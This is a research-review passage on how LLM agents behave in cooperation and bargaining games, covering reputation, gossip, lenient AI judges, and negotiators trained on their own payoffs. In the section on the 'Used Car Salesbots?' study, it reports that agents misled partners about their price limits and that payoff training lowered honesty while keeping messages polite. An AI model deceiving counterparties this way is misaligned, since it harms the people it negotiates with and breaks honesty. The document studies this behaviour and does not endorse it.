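Reputation had consequences here too, since donors could give less to agents who had been stingy. But *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* points out that the game had a finite horizon, so universal cooperation was not an equilibrium. The Claude agents may have valued a good record without considering that it would stop mattering at the end of the game, or they may have followed a cooperative norm that survived because populations that shared it did well.

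### When agents can drop their partners

Agents can also punish a partner with a bad reputation by refusing to deal with it again. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a system around this option, RepuNet, in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems). After each encounter, an agent writes an assessment of its partner and of itself, and decides whether to gossip about the partner and whether to keep it as a contact. The agents' prompts shape all of these decisions, and there is no fixed formula for reputation.

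The main experiments used 20 copies of GPT-4o mini, half described in their prompts as self-interested and half as altruistic. The copies played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and made investments in which a trustee could break its promise. The table shows cooperation rates in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
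|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

If all the agents played equally often, even the self-interested ones cooperated in at least 86% of their prisoner's dilemmas under the full system, and even the altruistic ones cooperated in at most 18% without it. The assigned characters therefore mattered much less than the system. In a check with two other models, cooperation rose similarly, from 10% to 95% for Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

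These results are hard to attribute to concern for reputation, because cooperation was only 2 to 4 percentage points lower without gossip than under the full system. Without gossip, agents formed opinions only from their own encounters, so a defector's other partners did not hear about the defection. Most of the effect seems to come from agents remembering their own partners and being able to drop them. Agents would then be cooperating out of direct reciprocity and to keep valuable partners, rather than out of concern about third parties.

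The self-assessments are another possible cause. Each agent rated its own trustworthiness and its inclination to help others, and these ratings became part of its memory. These repeated reminders might increase cooperation even if no other agent could respond. Ren and colleagues did not test self-assessments without partner assessments.

They also found that about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, and they contrast this with the human tendency to pass on bad news. Since 85% of the agents' choices were cooperative, the praise may have been mostly accurate, and it would be a problem only if defectors received it too.

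### Copying others or guarding a record

Agents in a cooperative population also often see others cooperate, and they may simply copy them. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, provides evidence for this in 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In the basic design, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names and divided points among each other for ten rounds. Each agent then made separate decisions about how to divide ten points between two others.

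Chen first showed that the effect of group names depends on whether an agent can keep points for itself. When agents had to give all ten points away, the names alone had a large effect, and GPT-4.1 mini gave 6.2 more points to a member of its own group than to an outsider. The difference fell to 1.8 when it could keep points for itself. A model's choices when it has nothing to lose are therefore a poor guide to what it would do when being fair means giving up something.

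In a later experiment, Chen replaced the ten rounds with four scripted histories. In the first, members of each group favoured their own side. In the second, everyone divided the points evenly. In the third, the agent's group favoured the other side. In the fourth, each group favoured its own side, but one member of the agent's group had always given the agent 0 to 2 points, while one outsider had always given it 8 to 10. The table shows how many more points the agent then gave to the member of its own group than to the outsider.

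| Model | Groups favour their own | Everyone divides evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy member, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | +6.0 | +1.2 | −5.0 | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +8.2 | +1.2 | −8.1 | −5.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Most models did what they had seen their group do. GPT-6 Astra divided the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions when the history it saw came from its own play with copies of itself, but it strongly favoured its group after reading about agents that favoured theirs. Its equal splits may have continued partly because every copy saw the others splitting equally. Claude Opus 5.5 copied favouritism toward outsiders but hardly any toward its own group, so something besides conformity also influences it.

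Copying could also help explain cooperation in populations with gossip. If the first few agents cooperate out of habit and the others copy what they see, cooperation can spread without any agent protecting its reputation.

The last column shows that many models can use an individual's record even when it conflicts with the group pattern. The 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest favoured their own group. Chen describes this as individual reputation overriding the group. Under the definitions used here, it is direct reciprocity, because the record shows how each candidate treated the agent itself.

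Another of Chen's experiments comes closer to testing indirect reciprocity. After the ten rounds, the agent learned that a member of its group had been caught cheating. Fourteen of the 15 OpenAI models then gave the cheater almost nothing, although the cheater had not wronged the agent directly.

None of these decisions could affect the agent's own reputation, because each was a separate call with no later rounds in which anyone could reward or punish the choice. Agents could also give up one point to disown the cheater publicly, which looks more like an attempt to protect a reputation. With 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, at least 96% of the agents did so. Claude Haiku 4.5 always did, Sonnet 5.5 did 12% of the time, and Opus 5.5 never did.

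But an agent might also pay to punish the cheater or to do what its group expects. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, far fewer copies of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o3 paid to disown the cheater. This is consistent with both conformity and concern about how the group would see them.

### Judges that are too forgiving

An agent benefits from protecting its reputation only if the other agents who judge it reward fair conduct. Language models can also be the judges, for example by reviewing sellers or deciding which agents others should trust.

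The difficult cases involve people who already have a bad record, because refusing to help a known defector could be either selfishness or justified punishment. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) compares four rules for such cases. All four approve of helping people in good standing and disapprove of refusing to help them.

| Rule | Helping someone in bad standing | Refusing to help them | Simulated cooperation |
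|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

The last column comes from a simulated population of 100 players, in which a benefit was worth five times its cost and everyone had the same opinion of each player. The players followed simple strategies and copied those who earned more.

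Image scoring gives donors too little reason to help if players with a bad record still get help often enough. Suppose that a donor's record depends only on its last decision, and that players with a bad record get help with probability *h*. A donor who refuses saves *c* but loses δ*b*(1 − *h*) in expected help next time. If *c* is 1, *b* is 3 and δ is 0.9, a donor who refuses loses 2.7 in expected help when *h* is zero. When *h* is 0.7, it loses only 0.81, which is less than the 1 it saves, so it does better by refusing.

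Under image scoring, refusing a defector damages a donor's record just as much as refusing anyone else. A donor who finds it worthwhile to protect its record therefore also finds it worthwhile to help defectors. The more donors do this, the higher *h* becomes, and the less a good record is worth. Rules that accept justified punishment avoid this problem because a donor can refuse a defector and keep its good name. (*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) uses the term "second-order" for rules that consider the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's action.)

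Pires and colleagues gave 21 models, most of them since replaced, 43,200 short descriptions of a person helping or refusing to help someone, and the models had to call that person "good" or "bad". Nearly all the models agreed when the recipient had a good reputation. When the recipient had a bad reputation, most approved of helping, but they differed on whether refusing was acceptable. Most models' judgments fell between image scoring and simple standing, which corresponds to cooperation rates of 50% to 75% in the simulation. Newer and larger models tended to be closer to simple standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

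Strictness can reduce cooperation when people disagree about who is bad. A donor may refuse to help someone it considers a defector, while an observer who thinks well of that person sees the refusal as unjustified. In simulations where players held private opinions, cooperation fell almost to zero under Llama 3.3's rule but stayed moderate under rules close to image scoring.

In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar leniency when they asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in a three-person public goods game. Their mathematical analysis had shown that the most robust rules require a player in good standing to contribute if both others are in good standing, but not if exactly one of them isn't. This denies a free rider any benefit as soon as one appears.

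Given only the rules and the players' reputations, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every situation, a pattern close to the image-scoring rule. Wei and colleagues then added background information, such as the aim of sustaining cooperation and resisting free riders. With this information, the models approved of withholding more often when both other players had bad reputations. When only one did, they approved of withholding in only a minority of the 50 runs. Wei and colleagues conclude that current models are "overly forgiving" as judges of reputation.

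Some forgiveness is useful. In part of the analysis, a population with too many bad reputations became stuck because players with a bad reputation had no way to regain a good one. Occasional undeserved good marks helped such a population return to cooperation.

The models in both studies only judged other players' choices and had nothing to gain or lose. The evidence for the loss of cooperation comes from simulations and mathematical analysis. The simulation by Pires and colleagues assumes that everyone adopts the model's verdicts, but real users might ignore a verdict they find too lenient.

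A judge that disapproves of refusals could also weaken fairness in bargaining. In Nowak, Page and Sigmund's model, responders known for refusing low offers get better ones. If a language model instead marked those responders as uncooperative and others avoided them, responders would have a reason to accept $2, and proposers would have less reason to offer $5. No model in these experiments had to judge a responder who had refused an unfair offer.

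## Negotiators trained on their own payoffs

Researchers can change a prompt to learn what a finished model responds to, but to learn what in its training made it respond that way, they have to change the training and see whether the model's offers change. If they start with two identical copies of a model and train only one, rewarding it for the money it wins, any lasting difference between the copies comes from the extra training.

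Such an experiment shows what a reward can do to a model, not how the model acquired its original behaviour. If a reward for profit makes a model keep 80%, its earlier equal offers could still have come from human text, human feedback or something else. Learners that have never seen human text fill part of this gap by showing how fair offers can arise without it.

### Equal splits by trial and error

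In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used Q-learning, the table-of-scores method described earlier, to simulate two such learners playing the ultimatum game with each other. The proposer could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the sum, and the responder chose one of the same three amounts as the minimum it would accept. Each player had a separate table for each role, with a row for each of the nine possible combinations of offer and minimum from the previous round.

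A round works like this:

1. Both players find the row that matches the previous round.
2. Each makes the choice with the highest score in that row or, 1% of the time, a random choice.
3. If the offer meets the demand, they divide the sum. Otherwise both get nothing.
4. Each player updates the score of the choice it made, and the players swap roles.

Suppose the learning rate α is 0.1 and the weight on future rewards γ is 0.9. Demanding 0.5 has a score of 2 and has just earned the responder 0.5. The best score in the next row is 4. The new score is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 4) = 2.21. The old score contributes 1.8, expected future rewards contribute 0.36, and the money just earned contributes only 0.05.

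The players choose at random at first, and many deals fail. Responders stop demanding 0.8 because they rarely get it, and proposers then have no reason to offer it. After about 60,000 rounds, nearly every round ends in a deal. When the responder would accept 0.3, a proposer who has been offering 0.5 tends to drop to 0.3.

The responder may then try demanding 0.5, at the risk of losing the 0.3 it would have received in that round. If the proposer raises its offer, the equal split becomes stable. If it doesn't, the responder goes back to accepting 0.3, and that split becomes stable instead. Two runs with the same settings can therefore end differently.

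As described earlier, these learners mostly split equally when α is low and γ is high, and otherwise tend to settle on the low offer. The outcome also depends on the size of the low offer. The table shows the results for α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. It also gives the weight on the future above which refusing a low offer is worthwhile, calculated with the formula in the section on repeated play.

| Low offer | How often players choose the equal split | Refusing pays if γ is above |
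|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Nearly always | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | About 80% | 0.5 |
| 0.45 | About half | 0.9 |

The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes fixed roles and a proposer who gives way after one refusal. But equal splits are the most common outcome where holding out is clearly profitable, and no longer the most common where it only breaks even.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that this kind of learning is enough to explain fairness without outside influences. Their simulation shows that it can produce fairness on its own, but not that it explains human fairness, because they measured the outcome after 100 million rounds. In a later review, Zheng and colleagues describe a similar result for the prisoner's dilemma, where players cooperate most if they value both past experience and future rewards. Short-sighted players also cooperate moderately if they retain enough experience.

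### A reward for equal gains

Training on a reward does not have to make a negotiator selfish. In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, Shea and Yu (2024) built a negotiator to play a used-car seller, with a reward that was highest when both sides gained equally. Earlier systems, including one that Mike Lewis and colleagues built in 2017 to bargain over bundles of items, had learned human-like strategies from collected dialogues.

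In Shea and Yu's exercise, the seller could not go below $12,500 and the buyer could not go above $13,500. The reward was based on the smaller of the two players' gains, minus $100 for what the researchers assumed each would get without a deal. It became negative if the seller got less than an equal share:

| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Seller's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,800 | $300 | $700 | −200 |
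| $13,000 | $500 | $500 | 400 |
| $13,200 | $700 | $300 | 200 |

The resulting seller reached more equal outcomes than several other negotiating systems. Training changed only a separate network that estimated how promising each position was, while GPT-3.5 generated the possible offers. The equal outcomes therefore came from both the new reward and whatever GPT-3.5 had already learned about reasonable prices.

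### A buyer rewarded for its savings

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rewarded a buyer only for its own gain. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights to buy everyday products from an untrained copy of itself. The reward is "verifiable" because a program can calculate it from the final price without human ratings:

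reward = (buyer's budget − price) / (buyer's budget − seller's cost)

With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, for example, paying $40 earns 0.5 and paying $32 earns 0.9. Failing to reach a deal earns zero, and offering more than the budget earns −1.

Before training, the buyer opened close to its budget. It soon learned to open very low, but sellers then walked away more often. It raised its opening offers for a while, then lowered them again, this time still closing about 90% of possible deals. In one negotiation with a budget of $56, the untrained buyer opened at $50 and raised its offer to $56 on its second turn. The trained buyer opened at $10 and paid $30.

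The table shows the buyer's average share of the available gain. GPT-5.4, which had no such training, is included for comparison.

| Seller | Untrained buyer | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller used in training | 24% | 84% | 44% |
| Same model, told to beg for a higher price | 15% | 70% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 41% | 18% |
| Same model as in training, told to refuse nearly all offers | 0% | 13% | 2% |

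The untrained buyer had no habit of equal division for training to remove. It started 26 percentage points below an equal share and finished 34 points above it. Against GPT-5.4, the same selfish training made the outcome more equal, because the untrained buyer had given nearly everything away. The figures for that seller are not quite consistent, though. Liu and colleagues report 0.408 both as the trained buyer's average reward and as its share of the gain on completed deals, although a quarter of its negotiations ended without a deal. If the reward is correct, the buyer's share on completed deals was about 54%, which is still close to half.

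Liu and colleagues attribute the other models' weakness against the begging seller partly to "artificial empathy". But GPT-5.4's share fell by only 2 points when the seller begged, compared with 14 for the trained buyer, so GPT-5.4 may simply be a less aggressive buyer whatever the seller's tone.

### Training one side or both

A buyer trained against a fixed seller can learn that seller's weaknesses. If the seller learns too, it may become harder to exploit. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tried both approaches with Qwen3-8B in *Used Car Salesbots?*. In each round, the buyer and seller each named a price at the same time and sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they made a deal at the price halfway between the two.

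The researchers first tested five other models without additional training. When both sides knew each other's limits, buyers received 50% to 56% of the gain and sellers 43% to 50%. When only one side knew both limits, the side that didn't know the other's limit received more. Uninformed buyers took 58% to 70%, and uninformed sellers took 62% to 68%.

Game theory predicts the opposite, and a norm of equal division doesn't explain the result either. The informed side could have worked out the midpoint and insisted on it, but usually settled for less than half. Generosity isn't an obvious explanation, because informed agents also tended to mislead their partners about their own limits. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side moved towards the other side's ambitious opening price.

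They also describe the models' average gain across both roles, about half, as the fair-split point. But when copies of one model trade with each other and nearly always reach a deal, that average must be close to half even if one side takes everything.

They then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward equal to its own share of the gain. In one version they trained only the buyer, in another only the seller, and in the third a single model that played both roles against itself. The table shows how far the average price moved from the untrained model's, as a percentage of the total gain. A positive number means the price moved in the seller's favour, and each range covers two training algorithms.

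| Who knows both limits | One side trained | Both sides trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Only the buyer | Buyer trained: −46 to −45 | +19 to +22 |
| Only the seller | Seller trained: +35 to +47 | −4 to +1 |
| Both | Not the condition used for training | +6 to +7 |
| Neither | Not the condition used for training | +15 to +23 |

Training one side moved the price strongly in its favour. In one case, the trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. How unequal a 45-point shift made the result depends on the starting price. If the untrained Qwen3-8B resembled the related Qwen3.5-9B, an informed buyer's share of the gain would have risen from about 35% to about 80%.

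Training both sides together moved prices less, but it generally favoured the seller and led to more failed deals, with losses of up to 14% of the total possible gain. Against an untrained partner, the jointly trained model raised prices by 9 to 27 points as a seller and lowered them by about 1 to 12 points as a buyer. When two such models negotiate with each other, their tougher offers can partly cancel out, so a small price change or a roughly equal split is not evidence that either side is still fair.

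However, the partner's ability to learn is only one possible reason why training against a fixed partner and self-play gave different results. Each model with a fixed partner trained in a single information condition, and the partner's behaviour had little randomness. Self-play covered all four conditions, with more randomness on both sides.

Training also lowered the agents' honesty, as rated by GPT-5.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The rating fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by as much as 0.72 for trained sellers, although the training did not directly reward lying. In an example from joint training, the messages remained as bland and friendly as before, while the price offers went beyond what the other side could accept. An agent can therefore become less willing to concede while staying polite, even if both traits originally came from assistant training.

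### When the reward weakened the bargaining

Rewarding a model for its own share doesn't always make it greedier. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights to trade when neither side knew the other's limit. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then trained on a reward while negotiating against a fixed copy of GPT-4.1.

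Imitation made the models tougher negotiators. It raised the smaller model's share as a buyer against GPT-4.1 from 22% to 41%, closer to an equal split. Training with a partly selfish reward then lowered that share to 20%. The results followed the same pattern against o3-mini, which the models had not negotiated with in training.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the design of the reward. Up to 1.5 of the 2.5 points were for using the negotiation software correctly and making consistent offers, and only 1 point was for the share of the gain. The model got none of that 1 point whether it walked away or accepted a deal at a loss. It therefore had little reason to be careful about which deals it accepted.

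As a seller, the larger model earned more after reward training, so its softer bargaining may have been a better way to earn money. After imitation, it closed only 49% of the possible deals with GPT-4.1. Even if it took 68% of the gain in each deal, the highest share reported for any price range, it would have earned only about 34% of the available gain per negotiation. After reward training, it closed 99% of deals with a 40% share of the gain, so it earned about 40% of the available gain per negotiation.

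The smaller buyer, by contrast, earned about 28% of the available gain per negotiation after imitation, counting failed deals as zero. After reward training, it couldn't have earned more than about 20%, even if it had closed every deal. Reward training reduced the share it was partly meant to increase, so the buyer's weaker resistance isn't evidence of fairness or good strategy.

Bergemann and colleagues chose an unchanging opponent because it gives the learner a stable target. Two models that learn together can also drift into strategies that work only with each other. But a model trained against an unchanging opponent can do worse against a different one. The share won by Liu and colleagues' buyer fell from 84% against the seller it trained with to roughly half or less against GPT-5.4. None of these studies varied only whether the opponent could learn.

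### Teaching GPT-4o to be selfish

The clearest test of whether training can remove fairness would start with a model that already splits equally. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which proposed an equal split in 96% of their ultimatum games, compared with 51% for people.

They also estimated GPT-4o's guilt parameter (its dislike of being ahead). Chen, Hansen and Lu describe the same project in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* and report a guilt estimate of 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people. The February 2026 version of the paper by Lu and colleagues gives 0.61. The envy estimates in the two accounts differ more, at 0.18 and 0.04, compared with 0.16 for people. In both accounts, GPT-4o's guilt was far above the human estimate and its choices responded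 little to changes in the payoffs.

Prompting GPT-4o to be self-interested changed its average behaviour but did not make it respond properly to the payoffs. Lu and colleagues therefore trained it on 400 worked examples of a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move. Each example contained the payoffs, a calculation and the choice that maximised the player's own expected points. The model learned by imitating these answers rather than by trial and error with a reward for points.

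A second version learned from a moral formula that gave equal weight to the player's own expected points and to what it would earn if everyone acted as it did. The guilt estimate fell to 0.22 in the self-interested version and 0.44 in the moral one. For the self-interested version, however, the effect varied greatly between games:

| Decision | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested version |
|---|---|---|
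| Cooperates after the partner has cooperated | 98% | 0% |
| Repays the investor in the trust game | 95% | 55% |
| Proposes an equal split in the ultimatum game | 96% | 100% |
| Accepts 15 points out of 100 when refusing pays 10 | 54% | 0% |

The training eliminated cooperation in the second move of the game it covered, and reduced repayment in the trust game by less than half. It did not reduce equal offers in the ultimatum game. The last row shows that training on selfish calculations made GPT-4o reject more unequal offers, even though a self-interested responder should accept 15 points rather than refuse and get 10.

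A high predicted risk of rejection could explain the equal offers. The self-interested version predicted that only 31% of responders would accept a split of 85 and 15. If that were right, proposing this split would earn an average of about 33 points (0.31 × 85 + 0.69 × 10, where 10 is the payoff after a rejection), compared with 50 from an equal split that the responder accepts. But 81% of the human responders accepted the 85–15 split, so proposing it to them would have earned about 71 points. The equal offers were therefore reasonable for a self-interested model, given its badly mistaken prediction. They may equally have reflected an earlier tendency that the training didn't change.

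Models that weren't trained on money can also play selfishly. Lu and colleagues gave the same games to OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, reasoning models optimised mainly for science, mathematics and coding. The models hardly ever cooperated or proposed equal splits, although they did accept offers as responders. OpenAI had not trained them on these selfish examples, but they differ from GPT-4o in too many ways for the comparison to show which part of their training explains the difference in play.

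### Surface habit or overwritten disposition

Fair behaviour that disappears after a short period of training was not necessarily superficial. People can change quickly too. In Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment, dictators gave far less after a short spell of uncooperative play than after cooperative play, but that doesn't prove that their generosity had never been a real disposition. Quick change shows that behaviour is flexible, and flexible behaviour can still come from a norm that people or models normally apply without calculation.

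How far the change spreads across games is more informative. If training had overwritten a single general disposition to be fair, fair choices should have become less common across games. GPT-4o's uneven results fit better with several partly separate habits, such as cooperating with a cooperator and offering half in the ultimatum game. This evidence is limited because GPT-4o could have kept offering half out of caution, even after losing a more general concern for fairness.

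What "overwriting" means also depends on how the model is trained. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' joint training used an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that leaves the original ones unchanged. Removing the adapter would restore the original negotiator, so whatever had produced its earlier offers was still in the original weights. But the same would be true of any behaviour, whether it came from a norm, a memorised answer or poor bargaining.

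Before training, the buyers in the study by Liu, Bergemann and their colleagues got less than a quarter of the gain. They conceded too much to count as fair, so a reward that made them demand more could bring them closer to an equal split. A model's willingness to give money away before such training is therefore a poor measure of how much fairness the training could remove.

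## Experiments that could tell the origins apart

An experiment that separates the origins has to change one incentive at a time and keep the rest of the prompt as constant as possible. It also needs a version in which the familiar fair behaviour costs money, because otherwise a model that is copying people may appear to be responding to the incentives.

### One game and its variations

Suppose a model divides 100 points with a partner who accepts any offer of 20 or more and refuses anything lower. The prompt states this rule, so the model does not have to guess. A selfish proposer who plays once, in private, offers exactly 20, and caution about rejection cannot explain a higher offer if the model believes the rule. The researcher can then vary the following:

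- The partner loses the power to refuse, and the selfish offer falls to zero.
- The same partner may return for another round, but leaves for good after any offer below 50.
- The model meets a new partner in every round. Either nobody learns of its earlier offers, or every partner sees them and refuses to deal with anyone who has offered less than 50.
- The prompt reports that the partner was generous or stingy in an earlier game, and that no further round will follow.
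- A new story hides the ultimatum game, or new payoffs make fairness unprofitable.

For the returning partner, the researcher needs values of δ on both sides of 0.375, the threshold above which equal sharing earns more than a low offer. Offering 50 every time earns 50/(1 − δ) points on average, while offering 20 earns 80 points once and nothing afterwards. Equal sharing therefore earns about 67 points at δ = 0.25 and 200 at δ = 0.75.

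The table shows how each origin predicts that the model's offer will change. "Copying people" means reproducing known human behaviour without weighing the payoffs.

| Change | Equal division | Avoiding rejection | Reciprocity | Repeated-game incentive | Reputation concern | Copying people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner cannot refuse | Same | Lower | Same | Same | Same | Lower |
| δ rises from 0.25 to 0.75 | Same | Same | Same | Higher | Same | Higher |
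| Later partners see the record | Same | Same | Same | Same | Higher | Higher |
| Partner was stingy before | Same | Same | Lower | Same | Same | Lower |
| A new story hides the game | Same, if it is still about sharing | Same | Same | Same | Same | Less like people |
| Fairness stops paying | Same | Lower | Same | Lower | Lower | Same |

An equal split could come from a learned norm or from strong inequality aversion. An experiment could separate the two by telling a dictator with 100 points to divide that the partner already has 60 points from elsewhere. A dictator who wants equal totals would then give 20, leaving both players with 80. One who follows a rule of halving the amount to be divided would still give 50.

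Testing every combination of six changes with two settings each would take 64 conditions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) used a smaller design of this kind for supply contracts, with 16 combinations of buyer type, first proposer and patience, and 15 negotiations in each. The most useful combinations for studying fairness are those where one change should cancel the effect of another. For example, a public record has no value to a model that will never meet another partner. If the model still offers more when its choice is public, concern about later partners cannot be the reason.

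Some studies vary several incentives without separating their effects. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) had groups of ten agents contribute to a shared pool. It varied whether they saw each member's contribution or only the average, and whether they expected exactly ten rounds or an indefinite game. But those who saw an agent's contribution would also play later rounds with it, so greater generosity in public could come from reciprocity or a repeated-game incentive as well as from reputation.

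*CoopEval* (2026) tested repetition and reputation separately and found that repetition sustained cooperation much more effectively. With reputation, models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. This is the opposite of indirect reciprocity, and it would have been hard to detect if the same partners had kept meeting.

### Two invented models

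Suppose a researcher tests two models in four of these conditions, with δ = 0.75 in the repeated and public games. The models and their average offers are invented.

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One private game | 46 | 20 |
| Repeated play with one partner | 48 | 42 |
| Public record, new partners | 47 | 38 |
| Dictator game | 45 | 5 |

Model A's offers barely change between conditions. If single offers had a standard deviation of 10 points and each condition had 50 runs, the standard error of a difference would be 2 points, so none of A's differences would be clear evidence of a real change. A also offers 26 points more than its partner requires in the private game. These results support a norm of equal division or inequality aversion, and count against avoidance of rejection, repeated-game incentives and reputation concern as the main cause. But A could have memorised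 "half" as the answer to such questions, or ignored the sentences that distinguish the conditions.

Model B offers what a selfish player would in the private game, and cuts that offer by more than half when the partner can no longer refuse. It offers 22 points more in repeated play and 18 more in public. These differences support a mixture of self-interested motives, though the 5 points it gives as dictator may reflect a little generosity.

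The averages can mislead, though, so the researcher needs the individual offers. A player who always offered the returning partner 42 would earn only 58 points, because the partner leaves after any offer below 50. Offering 20 would earn 80 points, and offering 50 every time would earn 200. But an average of 42 could also come from offering 50 in about 73% of games and 20 in the rest, which would mean that B usually finds the best strategy.

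The increases also should not combine into a larger one. If the same partner returned and the record was public, B would have no selfish reason to offer 60, because 50 already satisfies everyone.

### Making fairness costly

Model B may have learned from human text that people behave better when watched, and may therefore offer more in public without considering what later partners will do. This explanation is simpler than concern for its reputation, and the ordinary public condition cannot rule it out.

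The remedy is *reversal*, a test that changes the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour earns less than the alternative. In the costly version below, partners who see that a player has ever offered 50 refuse to accept less from that player, but still accept 20 from everyone else. The totals are averages for δ = 0.75.

| What later partners do | Always offering 50 earns | Always offering 20 earns |
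|---|---|---|
| They see no record | 200 | 320 |
| They avoid anyone who has offered less than 50 | 200 | 80 |
| They demand 50 from anyone who has offered 50 | 200 | 320 |

In private, a player gives up 30 points by offering 50 once. In the third version, it gives up 120 on average, because it has to keep offering 50 afterwards. A model that weighs its reputation against the points it gives up should offer 50 in the second version and 20 in the third. A model that merely associates an audience with kindness should offer more in both public versions than in private, and so should one that values a good name for its own sake, which doesn't count as a reputation concern here.

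An experiment can reverse the incentive in repeated play in the same way, by rewarding toughness. Suppose the returning partner demands 50 at first, but after refusing one low offer accepts 20 in every later round. A proposer who keeps offering 20 earns nothing in the first round and 80 in each later one. At δ = 0.75, this earns 240 points in total, compared with 200 from equal sharing. At δ = 0.25, it earns only about 27, compared with 67. A higher δ should therefore lower the offer of a model that calculates its payoff, but should still raise the offer of a model that associates a longer future with cooperation.

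A model that passes both reversals can follow payoffs, but it may have calculated only because the rules were strange, and could still rely on habit in the ordinary game. Changing a single number slightly helps with this problem. At δ = 0.25, for example, the partner who leaves after offers below 50 could instead leave only after offers below 35. Offering 35 every time then earns about 87 points, and the best offer rises from 20 to 35, although the wording and the chance of another round stay the same.

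Failing a reversal is harder to interpret, because the model may be following a norm, copying people or misunderstanding the rules. The researcher should ask separate copies of the model what each choice earns. The researcher should also look at responses to a range of fixed offers, as Bin Tareaf did in the game that paid responders 40 points to refuse. He warns that a researcher can't tell from an average rejection rate whether a model has a preference or is failing to respond to the situation at all.

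### When the wording changes with the incentive

Changing one sentence in a prompt can also change what a model infers about the rest of the situation. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini to act as a customer and varied the prices of 40 grocery products between zero and twice the normal price. When they asked the model to fill in what it had paid last time, its answer rose with the current price, although a randomly chosen price cannot affect the past.

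As prices increased, the model's simulated purchases first rose and then fell, whereas purchases among 991 people who answered similar questions only fell. The researchers wanted to change the price alone, but the model also inferred other things about the situation from it.

The same could happen in a bargaining experiment. A public record may suggest a marketplace with regular customers, while anonymity may suggest strangers who are unlikely to complain. Some models cooperated more when a prompt described a random ending with δ = 0, which is probably a related effect.

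Describing the situation more fully is only a partial solution. Gui and Toubia found that models give extra details too much weight simply because the prompt mentions them. Telling the models what the experiment varied worked better, and improved predictions of human behaviour in every model they tested. But when the aim is to learn how a model itself behaves, this information may lead it to produce the result the researcher seems to want. It would be sensible to run the experiment with and without the information and put more trust in effects that appear in both versions.

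Keeping other settings fixed is easier, but *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that researchers sometimes use a different temperature, the setting that controls randomness, in each condition. It also recommends separating language from identity. A researcher testing whether models split money differently in Spanish should therefore vary the prompt's language and the player's nationality independently.

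### The system prompt and other small changes

Chatbots usually receive a *system prompt*, general instructions from the developer that come before anything the user writes. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested how this prompt affects the choices of eight models in dictator games. Newer models have since replaced most of the eight. The researchers used eight system prompts, including an empty one, short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant", and longer ones based on those of commercial chatbots. With each prompt, they ran ten neutral wordings of the game ten times each.

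Most models usually split the money equally. Short system prompts generally made little difference, but the long ones from DeepSeek and Grok made Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini considerably more generous. The long prompt from Claude had little effect on any model. A result obtained with one system prompt therefore may not apply to the same model in a different product.

An empty system prompt is also just one condition, which few users encounter, so it doesn't reveal a model's true preferences. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* similarly describes its results as behaviour under a common set of prompts, not as the models' intrinsic bargaining bias.

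The ten wordings are as important as the system prompts. Suppose average offers differ between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, and between runs of one wording with a standard deviation of 5. With ten wordings and ten runs each, the standard error of the overall average is about 3.2 points. Increasing the runs from 10 to 1,000 per wording reduces it only to about 3.16, so adding wordings improves precision far more than adding runs. Using the same ten wordings in every condition also lets the researcher check whether the effect of, say, a public record appears in each of them.

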